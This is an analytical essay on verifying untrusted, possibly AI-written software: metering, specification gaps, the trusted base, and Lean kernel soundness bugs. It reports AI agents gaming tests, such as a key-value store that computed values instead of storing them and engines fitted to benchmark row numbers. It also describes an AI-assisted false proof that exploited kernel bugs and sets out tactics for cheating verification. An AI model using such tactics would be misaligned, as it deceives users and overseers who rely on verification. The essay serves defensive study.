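WebAssembly allows endless loops, but a reader's comment on LWN's *BPF as a safer kernel programming environment* (2022) points out that the Wasmtime runtime can limit execution with fuel and lets the host adjust the limit. Blockchains such as Ethereum call their version gas. Whoever submits a transaction sets a limit and pays for the gas it uses. If it runs out, the network undoes the transaction's changes but keeps the fee, so an attacker has to pay for the computation they waste.

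According to *SafeBPF*, the Linux verifier checks eBPF programs before they run and rejects any with more than 4,096 instructions, or a million for privileged users. But one instruction can call a kernel function that does a lot of work. In Raj Sahu's example, a loop function runs 1,000 times and each time starts another loop of 100,000 passes. The resulting 100 million print commands take about two minutes. Williams and Sahu (2023) note in *When BPF programs need to die* that this loop function can stall the kernel. A meter therefore has to count the work that permitted calls do for the component.

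Stopping a program partway through can cause damage. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* describes a timer that ends kernel extensions when they run too long. If an extension is inside a kernel function when the timer expires, Rex waits for the function to finish, because stopping earlier could leave the kernel's records inconsistent. A compressor without imports avoids this problem because it can't change anything outside its own memory.

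Metering can enforce a cap on any code, but code that exceeds the cap fails, so the caller needs a way to handle that failure. Crosby and Wallach found a good one in DJBDNS, a server that looks up internet addresses. After searching 100 entries of a list in its cache, DJBDNS stops and treats the address as missing. It then has to look the address up again, which is slower but harmless. A network monitor like Bro has no safe fallback, because letting unchecked traffic through helps intruders and blocking it gives an attacker a way to cut people off.

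The size of the cap matters too. Suppose an archive receives 100 files per second, and compressing one normally takes 5 milliseconds, so half a processor core is enough. With a cap of one second per call, a hostile compressor can keep 100 cores busy without exceeding it. A cap of 20 milliseconds reduces that to two cores, but the archive will store more files uncompressed because they take too long to compress.

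A proof avoids these refusals if its cost model is right. It is best to have both a proof and a meter where possible. If they count the same instructions, the host can set F to the proved bound, and the meter will stop a call only if one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. Fuel doesn't measure seconds, because the same instruction can be fast or slow depending on the cache. A timer does, but whether a file passes might then depend on how busy the machine is.

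### When the author wants the service to fail

Many proofs don't cover availability, which means that a service works when people need it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, with the help of AI agents. Their theorem says that when a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of several errors, such as those that can follow when memory runs out. It doesn't require the system to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 and see that it does. That is reasonable for xv6, but a hostile author could write a kernel that responds during tests and later stops responding, and the same theorem would hold.

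A sandbox makes it harder for the compressor to time a refusal for the worst moment. Without a clock, a network connection or memory of earlier calls, its refusals can depend only on the file it receives. An accomplice could still send a file that triggers a refusal, but the archive then stores that file uncompressed.

Refusing to decompress would be much worse, because the user might lose the only copy of a file. Fuel helps here too, because the sandbox that makes decompress return the same result every time also makes it run the same instructions. If the check at storage time used 40 million units of fuel, the same module will need 40 million units to restore the file next year, so the module's author can't include a slow path that runs only in an emergency.

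Redundancy protects against the remaining refusals. If each answer comes with a proof or passes a check, the user can run several components and take the first acceptable answer, so two components are enough to tolerate one refusal. Without proofs or checks, the user needs three in order to outvote one that might return a wrong answer. Djinnlang's specifications suit redundancy well because they allow only one output. A user who had run both models' first compressors on the 4 MB text would have received Claude's result even though the other program crashed.

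The components also need to fail independently. Two copies of one misaligned model might refuse the same file, and a bug in a shared runtime could stop programs from two different models. Each component needs its own allowance of time, memory and other resources, or one can starve the others. The newer version of seL4 can enforce this for processor time through capabilities that authorise a program to use that time, as Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes.

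The simplest form of redundancy for the archive is a standard file format. If the host checks each file with an independent zlib decompressor before storing it, any other program that follows the standard can restore the file, and the opaque component's author cannot withhold access to it.

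## Specifications that ask for too little

A compressor can be proved to restore every file and still save no disk space. If compress and decompress both return their input unchanged, they meet the round-trip contract, and the proof takes one line. The author can do this without fooling the proof checker or escaping from the sandbox, because the contract doesn't require compressed files to be smaller.

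### The worst component that passes

Let Pass be the set of all implementations that would get through the user's proofs, checks and limits, and let L(I) be what implementation I costs the user. An author who knows the rules can deliver any member of Pass, so all the user knows in advance is that

loss ≤ the largest L(I) for any I in Pass

A component from a hostile author is therefore acceptable only if the worst implementation that passes verification would be tolerable. The actual loss may be smaller if the author wants something other than to hurt the user, but it can't exceed that worst case, whatever the author's aims.

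A hostile author can expose the user to a much larger loss than a careless one. Suppose one in a thousand passing implementations costs the user $1 million and the others cost nothing. If a careless author's component is like a random pick from these implementations, the expected loss is $1,000. If the author is hostile, the user should plan for a loss of $1 million.

A new requirement removes implementations from Pass, so it can't raise the bound, but it lowers the bound only if it removes the worst ones. The table adds requirements to the compressor's contract one at a time. Each row gives something a hostile author could still deliver while meeting that requirement and all earlier ones. In the table, ref is a simple compressor with its own correctness proof.

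| Requirement added | What a hostile author can still deliver |
|---|---|
| decompress(compress(x)) = x | Files a thousand times longer than the originals |
| length(compress(x)) ≤ length(x) + 100 | A copy of x |
| length(compress(x)) ≤ length(ref(x)) | Files in a private format that no other program can read |
| Both functions follow the zlib standard, including for malformed files | A call that takes a thousand years |
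| Limits on steps and memory | A component that sends x over the network |
| A sandbox without imports, padded lengths and fixed release times | A message hidden in the choice among valid files |
| The component only picks one of 16 settings for a verified compressor | Up to 4 hidden bits per file, and compression no better than ref |

The second requirement sounds useful, and the archive's proof relied on it, but it still allows copying. The host can enforce the third requirement without a proof by also running ref and keeping the shorter file.

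Little harm is left by the last row. Suppose ref shrinks a customer's files to 40% of their original size and the opaque component could reach 35%. An author who dislikes that customer can withhold the improvement. On a terabyte of files, this wastes 50 gigabytes, or roughly a dollar a month at typical cloud prices.

The table may still be incomplete. Each row is there because somebody thought of a way a compressor could misbehave, and people have had decades to do that.

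### A database that stored nothing

Even without ill will, a component's author can find a requirement that everybody else forgot. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent was speeding up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed the tests, but it no longer stored data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each value when a test requested it.

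*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), by Stoica and colleagues, distinguishes two gaps that make this possible. A requirement gap arises when the written requirements leave out something people want. Here, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. A model gap arises when the conditions a check assumes differ from those in the real world, as when the check assumed that values follow a formula and real values don't. Lorica points out that closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other.

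A proof of the following contract would have ruled out this trick:

get(k) = v, where put(k, v) is the most recent put for k

The contract covers every v, so a program that computes a fixed f(k) violates it as soon as a user stores any other value. Random test values would have caught this program almost as reliably, since f(k) matches a random 16-byte value with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But other shortcuts remain. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives the example of a requirement to "put and get values" that doesn't mention crashes. An agent could meet this requirement and save time by never writing to disk.

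Proving that every answer is correct doesn't stop an agent from fitting its program to a speed test. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses GenDB-V, a system from Cornell in which AI agents write database engines and formally verify them. Its specialised programs, each built for one type of query, were on average 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading databases. Thomas Neumann, who developed one of those databases, found that most of the gain came from extra data structures that the programs built for particular queries while loading the data. The code also used the way the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows to calculate where matching rows were instead of searching for them. The code gives correct answers on every database, but a user with different data can't expect the same speed. The post recommends freezing the program before timing it on unseen workloads.

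The same advice applies to lean-zip, Kim Morrison's Lean version of zlib. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how AI agents repeatedly optimised it, with Lean rechecking the round-trip proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip needed 4.57 seconds to compress a 212 MB collection of files and a Rust program needed 5.77, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory. This seems an excellent way to get a fast compressor from honest agents. But the benchmark covers only one collection of files, so a hostile agent could make lean-zip perform badly on others without breaking the round-trip proof.

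### Proofs of almost nothing

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the label "verified" on AI-written code mixes up three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the proof?
- Does the contract that the verifier checked refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. For a method without a postcondition, the answer to the first question can be yes because there is little to prove. If the specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect that requires only that the result be at least 0, and the method has MaxCorrect as its postcondition, the answer to the second question is also yes. But the method may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

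Vempaty and colleagues first rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts, and a compiler translates them into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each exercise in three collections:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 1,625 of 1,640 | 2,217 of 2,280 | 9,731 of 10,550 |
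| Of these, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | About 11% |
| With a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs passed the basic tests. But for about nine in ten accepted programs, the verifier had checked no postcondition, only properties such as termination. The model may have copied the form of the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results, not the system. The middle row is the fairer measure, because a method can have a good postcondition that doesn't mention the separate specification file.

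In a second experiment, they used their own system, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two collections of Rust exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could be the cause, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

In the second collection, 1,316 programs passed verification, but only 535 (41%) also passed a set of checks that included whether the precondition and postcondition matched the requirement. Many of the others were probably better than their contracts required, so a hostile author could have delivered a worse program with an equally valid proof.

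Few people used to worry about this. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains that when a proof took years, researchers put their reputations behind it, so readers could assume they hadn't proved something trivial. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand. He wants people to stop calling a program verified and instead list the properties somebody has proved. That list is also the useful part for a user who applies the worst-implementation rule.

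### Letting a model write the contract

If models can write the code and the proofs, they might also write the specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Six models had to turn each problem's description into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The researchers then tested these specifications on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and wrong answers. Many of the tests came from the site's "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break each other's solutions.

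A specification succeeded only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current models would probably score higher.

If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct answers, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77%. So of its specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected. The model often failed to specify tasks that it could do. Of 187 problems with a single correct answer per input for which it had written a faulty specification, it could solve 153 as ordinary programming tasks.

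Faulty code can mislead a model that is writing a specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 incorrect C programs with their requirements, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Each model produced a well-formed, faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

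The three models together wrote 1,730 well-formed specifications, and 185 of them let the incorrect program pass. In 74 of these cases, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, the model had copied the bug from the code into the specification. These numbers are approximate because the researchers sorted the specifications with automatic tests that agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the results worse.

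One remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the specification, but this makes the proof harder to complete. On correct programs, verification succeeded for 23% of specifications when the models were given only the code, 18% when they were given the code and the requirement, and 9% when they were given the requirement and only the function's signature. One reason is that the verifier also needs loop invariants, which depend on the code.

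Loop invariants need much less trust than contracts, though, because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail, whereas a proof against a wrong contract may succeed and mean nothing. One person or model can therefore write the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, and the code's author can add the invariants later, provided the author can't change the contract or add assumptions. Wang and colleagues tried a two-stage method in which the model first reasoned about the contract without seeing the code. With several rounds of repair, the method raised the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 25% to 29%. But the model could still revise the contract after seeing the code, so the study didn't test a fixed contract.

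### Testing a specification

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean that the user wants 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. But there are several ways to find mistakes before asking the user to decide.

Mutation testing means changing the program on purpose to see whether the proof fails. If the run-length compressor is changed to increase a count by 2 instead of 1, the round-trip proof fails. But if the compressor and decompressor are both replaced with functions that return their input, a new proof succeeds, because the specification doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller. Any change that still passes is either harmless or evidence of a gap in the specification.

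Random changes to an implementation resemble the mistakes of a careless author. To test the contract against a hostile author, the user can ask a second AI model for the most harmful implementation it can find that still passes verification. If that implementation would do unacceptable harm, the contract is too weak. An acceptable result is weaker evidence about the contract, because much more harmful implementations may exist that the model did not find.

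Lahiri describes a version that needs no code. It takes a test with a known correct output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed output. One specification for finding the elements two lists share required each element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it for any input because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element.

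Some contracts are supposed to allow just one answer, and for these a proof can replace the search for damaged outputs. Write S(x, y) if the contract allows output y for input x. The statement to prove is

if S(x, y₁) and S(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

For sorting a list of numbers, the contract "the output is in order" fails this test, since it allows both 1, 2, 3 and the empty list for the same input. Adding "and contains the same items as the input" makes it provable that only one output is allowed. A hostile author then can't choose the answer, although that answer could still be wrong.

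Many formal specifications are logical statements that a computer can't execute directly. To run their tests, Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns such statements into ordinary Rust code. They also compared these tests with having a model judge the specifications. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 (26%) of 191 specifications that had failed at least one test. Running the specification is clearly better wherever someone has good examples of wrong answers.

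*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) checks a specification by translating it back into English. One model describes the specification without seeing the original requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. The requirement is hidden from the first model because a model that has just read "sort a list" may describe the specification as sorting even when part of that requirement is missing. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the result as containing all elements except the last, and the second model detected the contradiction.

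The tool was tested on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Its score was the average of how often it accepted faithful statements and how often it rejected faulty ones. It scored 88–93%, compared with 80–84% for a single model given both texts and no further guidance. All 182 faulty Dafny contracts in the collection had passed Dafny's verifier.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The tool caught slightly more of the faulty Dafny contracts than a single model given the same list of common errors (94.5% against 92.3%), but fewer of the faulty Lean statements (88.4% against 95.9%). A related version of the tool gave no advantage with the strongest judge. The faults were fairly simple changes, and a hostile author would look for subtler ones. The translation is probably most useful for helping people who can't read the formal language check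 a specification themselves.

A specification can also describe a program that people already use. For example, Claude's Python interpreter provably matches a formal description of CPython. According to OpenNET, Anthropic compared the two interpreters on 1.7 million random programs, and the few differences were all known edge cases.

If unknown differences affected a fraction p of random programs, the chance of seeing none in 1.7 million runs would be (1 − p)¹'⁷⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% if p is more than about 1 in 570,000. So the description is very probably right for nearly all programs of the kind the generator produces, but a deliberate exception could be far rarer. This test would also miss the 16-byte trigger, although in a specification the author would have to put the trigger where a reader can see it.

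A reference implementation may also be wrong. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions so far. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of those bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. A replacement that matched CPython exactly would also copy its bugs. That is often acceptable if the aim is to swap components without surprises, but it doesn't make the replacement safe.

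### What can be specified

Some components have specifications that almost completely determine their results, while others leave the author a lot of freedom.

| Component | What determines the right result | What a hostile author can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Decompressor | The published file format | Nothing about the output for a valid file |
| Exact arithmetic | The mathematical definition | Nothing about the result |
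| Parser for an unambiguous format | The grammar | The wording of error messages |
| Replacement for an existing program | The old program's behaviour | Whatever the comparison ignores, such as speed |
| Route planner | Rules for valid routes | Which valid route to take |
| User interface | A few rules, such as readable text | Wording, layout and emphasis |
| Research code | Often nothing, since the answer is unknown | Data, settings and analysis |

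For the first four, somebody has already settled what the right result is. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool generated correctness specifications for 1,276 translations, so nobody had to define "correct" for each one. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 3 months of work for the translations and 2.5 years for the proofs.

The other three are harder to specify. A planner's contract can require a route that reaches the destination and obeys the traffic rules, but many routes do, and a hostile planner could pick one that passes its author's shop. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. One can prove that a seat holds a certain weight, but there is no formula for whether it is a good seat. Research code has the further problem that people run it to find out something they don't know. In a test with sabotaged copies of machine-learning projects, the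 best AI auditor and AI-assisted people each missed the planted flaw nearly half the time, even with five guesses.

Software in the middle often follows unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with these rules. Automated tools rarely detect them because the program doesn't crash. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. This suggests that models can recognise some missing requirements, which a person could then add to the contract.

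### The dispute over guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a far more ambitious use of specifications, to provide guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The compressor already fits this pattern, but its world model only has to describe a computer.

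Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so they can guarantee something about the physical world only if the model of it is accurate. The dangers that worry people most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough. For example, one might prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine allows only sequences on an approved list, but proving that the machine never makes anything harmful would require knowing what every possible sequence does in a human body.

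Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois describes a more everyday problem in *Specifications Don't Exist*. Most software has no specification to verify it against, and engineers may never have agreed on what it should do in unusual cases. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* supports this, noting that people often discover what they want only by using the program.

Supporters of the guaranteed-safety approach can reply to Dickson that a model can be deliberately conservative, including every outcome that might occur rather than predicting exactly what will happen. The car monitor in the Simplex architecture does this when it accounts for any command the untrusted controller might send. Dalrymple and colleagues also treat world models and specifications as matters of degree, so a weaker guarantee can still be worth having. This reply is good for braking distances but much less convincing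 for diseases, where almost nothing would probably be allowed under a model that included every possible outcome.

One reply to Dodds is that people can often borrow a specification or write a useful part of one. Anthropic took the specifications for its no-crash theorems from existing fuzz tests. Lahiri recommends starting with the points where different readings of a request lead to different programs. The tool TiCoder finds such points and asks the user whether a particular result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, using it raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions, as proofs become easier to produce.

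Dickson's objection is weak for components that only turn data into other data. A decompressor's contract, for example, doesn't describe the outside world, so the only physical assumptions left are about the computer. Dodds's objection is harder to answer, because partial specifications work much better against careless authors than against hostile ones, who will look for whatever the specification omits.

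Sometimes the user can change the task until it has a complete specification. For example, they can ask the route planner for the shortest route on a fixed map, with ties broken by a fixed rule, rather than just a good route. A small program can then check the answer, so the planner's author can no longer divert anyone past the shop. The user gives up the chance of a more scenic route.

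## The proof checker and everything else that must be trusted

Even a complete specification and a valid proof give the user only a conditional guarantee:

if everything in the trusted base is right, then beh(I) ⊆ beh(S)

For a compressor with a correctness proof in Lean, the trusted base has at least six layers. One layer contains the runtime and the glue code. The runtime is support code that comes with a programming language and does jobs such as reserving memory. The glue code connects the proved functions to files, networks and other programs.

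| Layer | What it has to do | What an error could do to the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | State what the user wants | A component with a valid proof does something unwanted, such as saving no space |
| Machine model | Describe how the computer behaves | The theorem holds only for an imaginary computer, as with the one-byte counter |
| Proof checker | Reject every invalid proof | Any component can pass, including one that destroys files |
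| Compiler | Translate the source code faithfully | The source restores every file, but the program that runs doesn't |
| Runtime and glue code | Reserve memory and pass on the right data | An attacker overwrites memory, or the proved functions receive the wrong bytes |
| Hardware | Carry out instructions as documented | Correct instructions give wrong results |

Hardware can have errors. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly. A hostile author who knew of such a fault could write a component that has a valid proof but misbehaves only on the faulty chip.

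Most of these errors do limited damage. A mistake in the machine model, for instance, affects only programs that use the misdescribed instruction. But an error that lets the proof checker accept a false theorem, called a soundness bug, can invalidate every result, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number a gives 0 = a, so all numbers are equal. A computer stores each file as a number, so all files are equal too, and the checker would accept a proof of the round-trip contract even for a decompressor that always returns an empty file.

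### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of the same data on several computers, and the proofs cover the protocols that keep these copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs:

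| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's didn't guarantee that a request takes effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | One could pass an incorrect program if a signal from the operating system interrupted it |
| Glue code | 11 | Verdi's assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Chapar's proved algorithms assume a reliable network, but its glue code sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could then overwrite a newer value. In assume-guarantee terms, no other part of the system guaranteed the reliable network that the proved part assumed.

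Many known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs are in the protocols, so finding none in the proved protocols is good evidence that the proofs worked. But the sample was small, and Fonseca and colleagues may have missed bugs in other layers because they concentrated on source code and specifications.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment with lean-zip, a verified version of zlib, which had a similar result. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to find vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code but did find the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. When a program requests memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the requested size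 is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to a small number, just as the one-byte counter goes from 255 to 0. The program then writes a lot of data into a tiny space. The flaw affected every version of Lean at the time, and no proof about lean-zip could have exposed it, because such proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

Cryspen, which develops libcrux, defended its verified cryptography in February 2026 after people found several bugs in the library. Bhargavan replied for the company that all the known bugs were in unverified code. One was in code that substitutes for a processor-specific instruction, and the modern machines used for testing never ran that code. Another was in a wrapper around code from HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. HACL* itself has about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code and 1,800 lines of unproved C, which is little more than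 1% of the total. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but most of the bugs users reported were in the unproved C.

Cryspen's reply convincingly defends the proofs, but it is less reassuring for users, who run the wrappers along with the verified code and may have thought "formally verified" covered both. Cryspen has since begun rewriting its documentation to say more precisely what it has proved.

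In all three cases the proved code held up, and the bugs were mostly in thin layers of unproved glue code next to it. These bugs were honest mistakes, but a hostile author who also writes the glue code can put sabotage there and deliver a valid proof of the rest. So the glue code should come from someone else, and be short enough to read, or have its own proof.

### What a hostile author can do to a proof

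Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit the system. It counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. That is a sensible default, although there is little sign of such attacks so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

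The crudest trick is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Nearly all Lean proofs rest on a few standard axioms, but an author can add others, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, so this trick is easy to detect. *ProofGate* describes an audit of 635 proofs by two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and none used axioms beyond a permitted set, which included trust in Lean's compiler. This is reassuring about those two systems, but provides little evidence about a model that tries to cheat.

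The list of axioms a proof uses can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof that used two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0. Nobody had changed the proof, but the newer release used a different library theorem for one step. Users should therefore check that every axiom is on a permitted list, rather than expect a proof to keep using the same axioms.

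An author can also redefine a term so that a familiar statement means something else. For example, the file might define its own compress, which just copies its input, and prove the round trip for that function while the user installs a different one. Someone who read only the theorem's last line would see nothing wrong.

Checking a proof can be dangerous because a Lean file may contain programs that help construct proofs, and Lean runs them while processing the file. They run with the permissions of whoever is checking the proof, so a malicious one could delete files or tamper with the proof checker's memory. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), argues against banning these programs, because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's stored files directly. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof, has to reject bad proofs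 on its own, in a separate process.

Software around the kernel can also give a false impression. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a low-level function for extracting pieces of text. The bug was not in the kernel's logic, but it made Lean's editor show the blue check marks of a proved theorem next to a nonsensical proof of a few lines.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

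The kernel had soundness bugs of its own in 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

The bug was in how the kernel handled data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel first translates such a definition into a simpler form. If the definition contained a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared in the translation and the kernel never checked it, so an invalid expression there could get through. The part of Lean that people normally use would have caught the mistake, but a program can bypass it and send a definition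 straight to the kernel.

The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language. De Moura explains that the version of nanoda in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had just fixed. The proof exploited the bugs in both kernels. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

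A second proof checker gives less protection against a hostile author than against a careless one. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one in a million faulty proofs, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. That calculation is reasonable for a careless author, but a hostile author can search for a faulty proof that exploits a bug in each checker. The second checker still helps, because the author now needs two bugs instead of one.

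Other soundness bugs turned up around the same time. Lean (2026) reports one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if the proof author's program ran in the same process as the kernel, so running the kernel separately is enough to stop such attacks. The Collatz bug was more serious because the kernel accepted an invalid finished proof, even with Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in its release notes.

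An OpenAI researcher then used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. But Lean's notes on another soundness fix describe a false proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. Breitner recalls that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years before this. AI models have made such bugs much easier to find for developers who want to fix them, and presumably for anyone who wants to exploit them.

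### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, discusses what to ask about an AI-written proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His four questions are:

- Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second kernel accept it?

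The formal statement can be hard to check. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert needs only a moment to notice this, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved with AI, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He considers Axiom's proof of the statement by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This is good evidence if the author is honest, since a mistaken definition would probably make the proof fail, but a hostile author could choose definitions that make the proof succeed.

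Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the informal one. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume so.

Compiling the code can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox on his own computer, which ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

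The website Artificial Wasteland asked the same four questions about 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but comparing the pages with the theorems turned up 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean.

Lean's comparator automates much of this. Lean recommends always using it for a proof that might be malicious. It works roughly as follows:

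1. The user supplies a file with the statement to prove, the definitions it needs and a list of permitted axioms.
2. Comparator compiles the author's file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data.
3. It checks that the author proved the user's statement, with the user's definitions, and used only permitted axioms.
4. A kernel checks the exported proof in a process where none of the author's code has run.

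For the compressor, the user's file must refer to the exact compress and decompress functions that will go into the archive. If it does, the author can't swap in easier functions, add axioms or tamper with the kernel's memory. The main remaining way to get a false claim accepted is to write a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel.

Running several kernels makes it harder for an invalid proof to be accepted. Lean 4.35.0 introduced a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the command's strictest mode uses four additional kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. External kernels can't yet handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

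A better defence is to prove a kernel correct. Claude wrote such a kernel, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the kernel can never accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

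The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. To exploit this apparent circularity, someone would have had to hide a false proof in con-leche's development, and other kernels can recheck that proof too. People still have to read the theorem that states what con-leche guarantees, especially because an AI model wrote the checker.

Paulson, who created Isabelle and has worked on proof assistants for decades, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's problems come from putting too much in the kernel. In Isabelle and similar systems, the kernel contains only a few basic rules. Developers use these rules to build recursive data types and functions outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction can't lead to a false theorem. The work is tedious, but it keeps the kind of code that caused the Collatz bug out of the trusted base.

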